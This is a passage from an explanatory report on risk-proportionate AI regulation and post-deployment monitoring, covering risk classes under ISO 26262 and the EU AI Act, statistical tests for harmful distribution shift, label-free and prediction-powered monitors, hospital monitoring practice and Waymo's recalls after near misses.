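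A continuous scale would avoid jumps in requirements between classes but could be falsely precise. Estimates of error costs are often uncertain by a factor of ten, so a regulator who required 14% more tests for 14% more harm would be relying on differences nobody can measure. Developers also need to know the requirements before they design the product. The jumps cause fewer problems if the class sets only the minimum amount of testing and the developer calculates whether more is needed.

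Classes can also ignore how many people a system affects. Exposure ratings under ISO 26262 do not depend on how many cars are sold. Suppose a system that meets the ASIL D target has one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and each car runs for 400 hours a year. The same level would apply to a fleet of 1,000 cars, which would have one such failure in 250 years, and to a fleet of 10 million, which would have 40 a year.

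This is defensible for someone in a car, who deserves the same protection however many of those cars are sold. It is harder to defend for a regulator concerned with total harm, since a fixed limit on total risk would allow each car in the larger fleet only one ten-thousandth of the failure rate. Mougan and colleagues suggest using the number of potential users as an early sign that a model needs more evaluation.

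### Graver uses and the wrong sector

A system's risk class can become wrong even if the system does not change. A company might sell software for sorting photographs, and a customer might later use it to identify suspects. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and has all of a provider's duties. The customer would have to produce evidence for the new use.

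This rule does not help when the new user is a private person. Someone who cooks a mushroom after consulting a field guide app has not become a provider and will not carry out an external validation. The app's developer can foresee this use, so it makes more sense to place the duty on the developer, even if the app has a disclaimer.

A law that classifies systems by sector can miss dangerous ones, such as the mushroom app. The product laws in Annex I and the uses in Annex III do not cover an ordinary identification app, so it is not classed as high-risk even though a wrong answer can kill. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only in areas the annex already covers, and food gathering is not one of them. General product-safety law still applies to the app but, unlike the rules for high-risk systems, does not require representative data.

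The opposite mistake, classifying a low-harm system as high-risk, is easier to correct. Software that files job applications in the right folder belongs to a listed area but may do little harm. The Act exempts such systems if they perform only a narrow procedural task and do not profile people, but the provider has to document why the exemption applies.

A company can usually tell whether its product is on a sector list. Sector lists also cover harms that are hard to express as an injury or a sum of money, such as being unfairly refused a job. But a list needs a supplement for dangerous uses that its drafters did not foresee, and the FDA's two factors could serve as one. An app that tells a cook whether something is safe to eat, when the cook has no other source of advice, strongly influences a decision that could be fatal, so it would be high-risk whatever its sector.

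## How to detect harmful shift after release

Tests before release cannot cover changes that happen afterwards, such as a hospital buying new scanners or a city closing a freeway lane. Whoever runs a system therefore has to keep checking it in use and decide in advance what counts as a reason to act.

### Why a test for any change raises too many alarms

One way to check for shift is to test statistically whether new data differ from old data. With enough cases, such a test will detect almost any difference, however trivial, so in a busy system it would eventually raise an alarm even if the system's errors had not increased. Each alarm requires an investigation, and too many can lead staff to ignore them, as with sepsis alerts.

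Tests for any change can also miss harmful shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one on simulated data in which the balance between two categories changed. The test behaved much the same during a slow drift that kept the error rate within tolerance as during one that pushed it well above tolerance. When the shift had happened before monitoring began, the test found nothing, because the data did not change during monitoring. Evidence of a change can also fade once the new conditions have lasted for a while.

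Reacting to every change in performance is no better. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a Covid-19 diagnostic system whose c-statistic stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. A hospital that acted on the lowest quarter might have been responding to ordinary variation.

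### Testing whether risk has passed a limit

The alternative is Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shift, which checks whether the system's risk, meaning its expected loss per case, has risen by more than the tolerance. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the finished system on labelled cases from the original conditions, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its original risk.
2. As labelled cases arrive from live use, keep updating a lower confidence bound on the current risk.
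3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound passes the original upper bound plus the tolerance.

MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for an open-source library, gives an example. The upper bound on the original error rate is 8% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds 13%. If the system gets 16% of the first live cases wrong, the lower bound might still be only 11%, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the error rate stays at 16%, more cases will eventually lift the lower bound above 13%. In the tutorial's simulations, the monitor raised no alarm when the data were stable, detected an abrupt shift soon after it happened, and took longer to detect a slow drift.

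While risk stays within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. However, small breaches are hard to detect. In one simulation with 1,000 original test cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line was about 7.5 points above the measured rate. An operator with a tight tolerance needs many original test cases as well as many live ones.

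The method works for any kind of shift, but "current risk" means the average over all live cases so far, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a system gets 5% of its first 10,000 cases wrong and 15% of later cases wrong. The average reaches the limit only after another 10,000 cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any test does. False alarms will then recur, but the operator can keep them at least 10,000 cases apart on average by allowing each test a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

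### Why the bound must hold at every look

An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong when it is computed once, at a planned sample size. A monitoring team looks again whenever new cases arrive, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty looks at separate batches would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. If each look instead covers all the cases so far, the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard bound set to allow a 10% error rate stayed within that limit at any single look but soon exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

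One solution is to divide the permitted error among the looks. The first look could use about 3 of the 5 percentage points, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, which keeps the total within 5%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap between looks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. One type relies on an imaginary gambler who bets that the error rate is above, say, 13%. If the true rate is 13% or lower, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%. If the gambler reaches that amount, the monitor can rule out an error rate of 13% or lower, however often anyone has checked. This type assumes a constant error rate, so they use another type for live data that may drift.

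### Fog and off-centre digits

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with about 80.5% accuracy. They let it return several candidate labels when it was unsure, and tuned it so that the right label should be missing from at most 10% of the lists. They used 1,000 images to bound the original risk, set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and added artificial fog at three levels of severity. Only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm, while the lighter fog visibly shifted the data but was benign for this system.

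People can misjudge how harmful a shift is by looking at it. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the picture was arguably the change that mattered least to the human eye, but it reduced the network's accuracy the most. The alarm was consistent across five separately trained networks.

### How stakes affect detection time

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound for losses between 0 and 1. After *n* labelled cases, with a chance δ of being wrong, the lower bound is below the observed average by

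> margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

To confirm a breach, this margin has to shrink to the excess, the amount by which the true risk exceeds the limit. Rearranging gives

> labelled cases needed ≈ ln(1/δ) / (2 × excess²)

With a 5% chance of error, that is about 1.5 divided by the square of the excess. The table assumes 100 labelled cases arrive each day.

| Excess over the limit | Labelled cases | Time | Errors beyond the limit in that time |
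|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 600 | 6 days | 30 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 5 months | 150 |
| 0.5 points | 60,000 | 20 months | 300 |
| 0.1 points | 1.5 million | 41 years | 1,500 |

These figures are for a single planned check, which has only about an even chance of confirming the breach. Bounds that are valid at all times require more cases. If the team checks after every 100 cases and divides the permitted error as described above, confirming an excess of 5 points takes about 1,900 cases instead of 600.

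Hoeffding's bound overstates the number of cases needed when errors are rare, because it assumes that losses vary as much as possible. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the true error rate is 1%. An approximate calculation using the actual variance shows that detecting the breach takes about 1,100 cases instead of 60,000. If the limit is 0.05% and the true rate is 0.1%, it takes about 11,000. The tighter limit still takes ten times as long to check, and in both cases the system makes about five more errors than the limit allows before anyone can confirm the breach.

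A photo service could easily accept five extra errors, or even 300, while waiting to confirm that its error rate has exceeded the tolerance, but waiting for five would be indefensible if each error could kill someone. Confirming a breach from outcomes alone takes longest in the uses with the tightest tolerance, where waiting could also do the most harm.

### Monitoring with few or no labels

Labels can take years to arrive, as when a model predicts a heart attack within ten years, and automation can remove them altogether. If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer compare its reports with a radiologist's routine readings. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software reports as normal, because there will probably be too few reports of adverse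 events to rely on.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace live labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. When this prediction exceeds a threshold, the second model flags the input as a likely large error. They use labelled cases from the original conditions to choose the threshold that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. In live use, the monitor counts flags, subtracts the share of wrong flags expected from the original data, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the result has risen too far. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it mostly ranks large errors above small ones.

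They tested this on four datasets about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They created shifts by leaving certain kinds of case out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts it would have found with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, when given estimated errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts between states and years in US census data, the new method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although just 2% of its alarms were false.

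The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of cases wrongly flagged is no higher in live use than in the original data. This was true in only about half of the shifts tested, though when the share rose, the increase was often below one percentage point. An operator cannot check this condition without labels. The method can also miss concept shift, because the flags depend only on the inputs, so errors can rise while the number of flags stays the same.

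Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many provisional labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

> estimated risk = provisional error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − provisional error rate on labelled cases)

For example, suppose the provisional labels give an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled cases and 15% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 18%. The provisional labels understate the error rate on the labelled cases by 3 points, so adding 3 points to the 20% gives an estimate of 23%. This estimate is correct on average even if the labelling model is poor, because the true labels correct for the model's bias. A better labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, and the full method gives less weight to provisional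 labels that carry little information.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, each time step included one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The average risk passed the limit at step 600. A method that used both labelled and unlabelled cases raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only labelled cases did so at step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. When the researchers gave a language model harder questions, its risk passed the limit at step 280. The method that used both kinds of case raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only labelled cases did so at about step 530.

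The provisional labels therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first test and an eighth in the second. That is useful, but far from a substitute for more true labels. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer. Staff also have to pick at random which cases to label. If they label only the cases that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

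### Early signs that need no outcomes

Tracking how often a system is used can reveal some problems before anyone can count errors. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms about 10,000 times a week. Staff noticed that the weekly run counts of two algorithms had fallen to zero. In one case, the description attached to a type of scan had changed, so the images no longer reached the algorithm, and staff corrected the routing. In the other, changes to the clinic's computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because another model already did the same job. A surge in reviews of one algorithm's results was a false alarm about performance, caused by a new user who was clicking on the wrong results.

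Hospitals can also monitor the images, the software's output and the reactions of staff. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried all three by running past chest X-rays through two commercial products at two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the monitoring platform. Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix. For each finding, such as a particular abnormality, the platform checked whether the odds of the software reporting it had doubled or halved. The researchers set each alarm limit so that stable software would have about a 5% chance of crossing it. If a hospital monitors ten findings for both rises and falls, it has twenty limits and will get an average of one false alarm when nothing has changed. A winter rise in pneumonia could also trigger an alarm, even if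 the software still reads every X-ray correctly.

At one trust, radiology staff accepted the software's answers more often over ten reading sessions. The researchers suggest automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The staff might also have learned when the software was reliable, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Crashes are rare, so near misses are a useful early sign of harmful shift in self-driving cars. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Counts of near misses depend on how closely people look for them, so a rise after press coverage may reflect more reporting rather than more danger.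 But passing a stopped school bus is serious enough to justify an investigation after a single case.

### Matching the response to the stakes

Operators can respond to a warning without shutting a system down. The table arranges the options roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the shift and keep watching | Errors are cheap and easy to undo | The errors continue |
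| Retune the decision threshold | Prevalence or error costs have changed, but the scores still rank cases well | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
| Add human review | People can recognise the errors in time | Reviewers may tire or defer to the system |
| Restrict the conditions of use | The errors occur in conditions that staff or the system can identify | People lose the benefit in those conditions |
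| Withdraw the system | The harm is severe and no safe conditions are known | People lose the whole benefit |

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments define a warning threshold and a stop threshold. Crossing them can lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. The model should be retrained only after staff have found the cause, because it could learn the fault if retrained on data from a faulty scanner. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises repeating all pre-release tests after any change to the model.

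The rule for setting a decision threshold also applies to alarms. If ignoring a real breach would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, the operator should pause whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 1%. Waiting until a breach is nearly certain makes sense only if a needless pause would do far more harm than ignoring a real breach. Essex Police took a similar approach when it paused live facial recognition over possible accuracy and bias risks.

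### Restricting robotaxis after near misses

Waymo has acted after very few events. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars entered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions the same day and began a recall of 3,791 vehicles four days later. The event showed that the cars could drive onto a flooded road, where any car can lose control, but not how often they would.

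Waymo's response to freeway construction zones took longer. Robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs and into closed zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

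The problem came back, or a similar one appeared. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had entered restricted construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company filed another recall but had no final fix, so the cars were staying off freeways.

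Restricting freeway driving before anyone was hurt was sensible, but deciding when to lift the restriction was harder. If the old software caused 13 entries over a certain distance, then by the rule of three, driving about a quarter of that distance without an entry would be good evidence that the new software was better. Showing that it had removed nine-tenths of the risk would take more than twice the original distance without an entry. The school-bus problem also continued after an update. Waymo said its new software of 17 November 2025 made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the company had announced updates (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

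### Medical AI in use

The Mayo Clinic also restricted an algorithm, though the stakes were much lower. The algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and brain so that specialists can make 3D images. It began to fail often on scans from new CT scanners. Individual failures looked unrelated, but an annual review traced them to very large images and very thin slices. The clinic stopped sending such scans to the algorithm while it developed a new model. Specialists typically needed 44 minutes without the algorithm's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it. But the algorithm had often run for over an hour on the largest scans before failing, so the restriction saved time.

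Regulators ask more of medical device makers than of hospitals. EU law requires makers to monitor their devices in use, in proportion to each device's risk class. In the United States, makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. They can also agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA. *PRIME 2.0* explains that such a plan describes future changes to a model and how the maker will carry them out, so the maker may not need a new application for each update. The plan makes it easier to repair a model after a shift, but someone still has to detect the shift.

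Much of that work falls to hospitals, which see the patients and outcomes. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, advises them to base the frequency of monitoring on the possible effect on patient safety. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which only 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it, as of 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. At Mayo, before systematic monitoring began that year, radiologists were often the ones who discovered that an algorithm's results were missing, while patients' reports waited.
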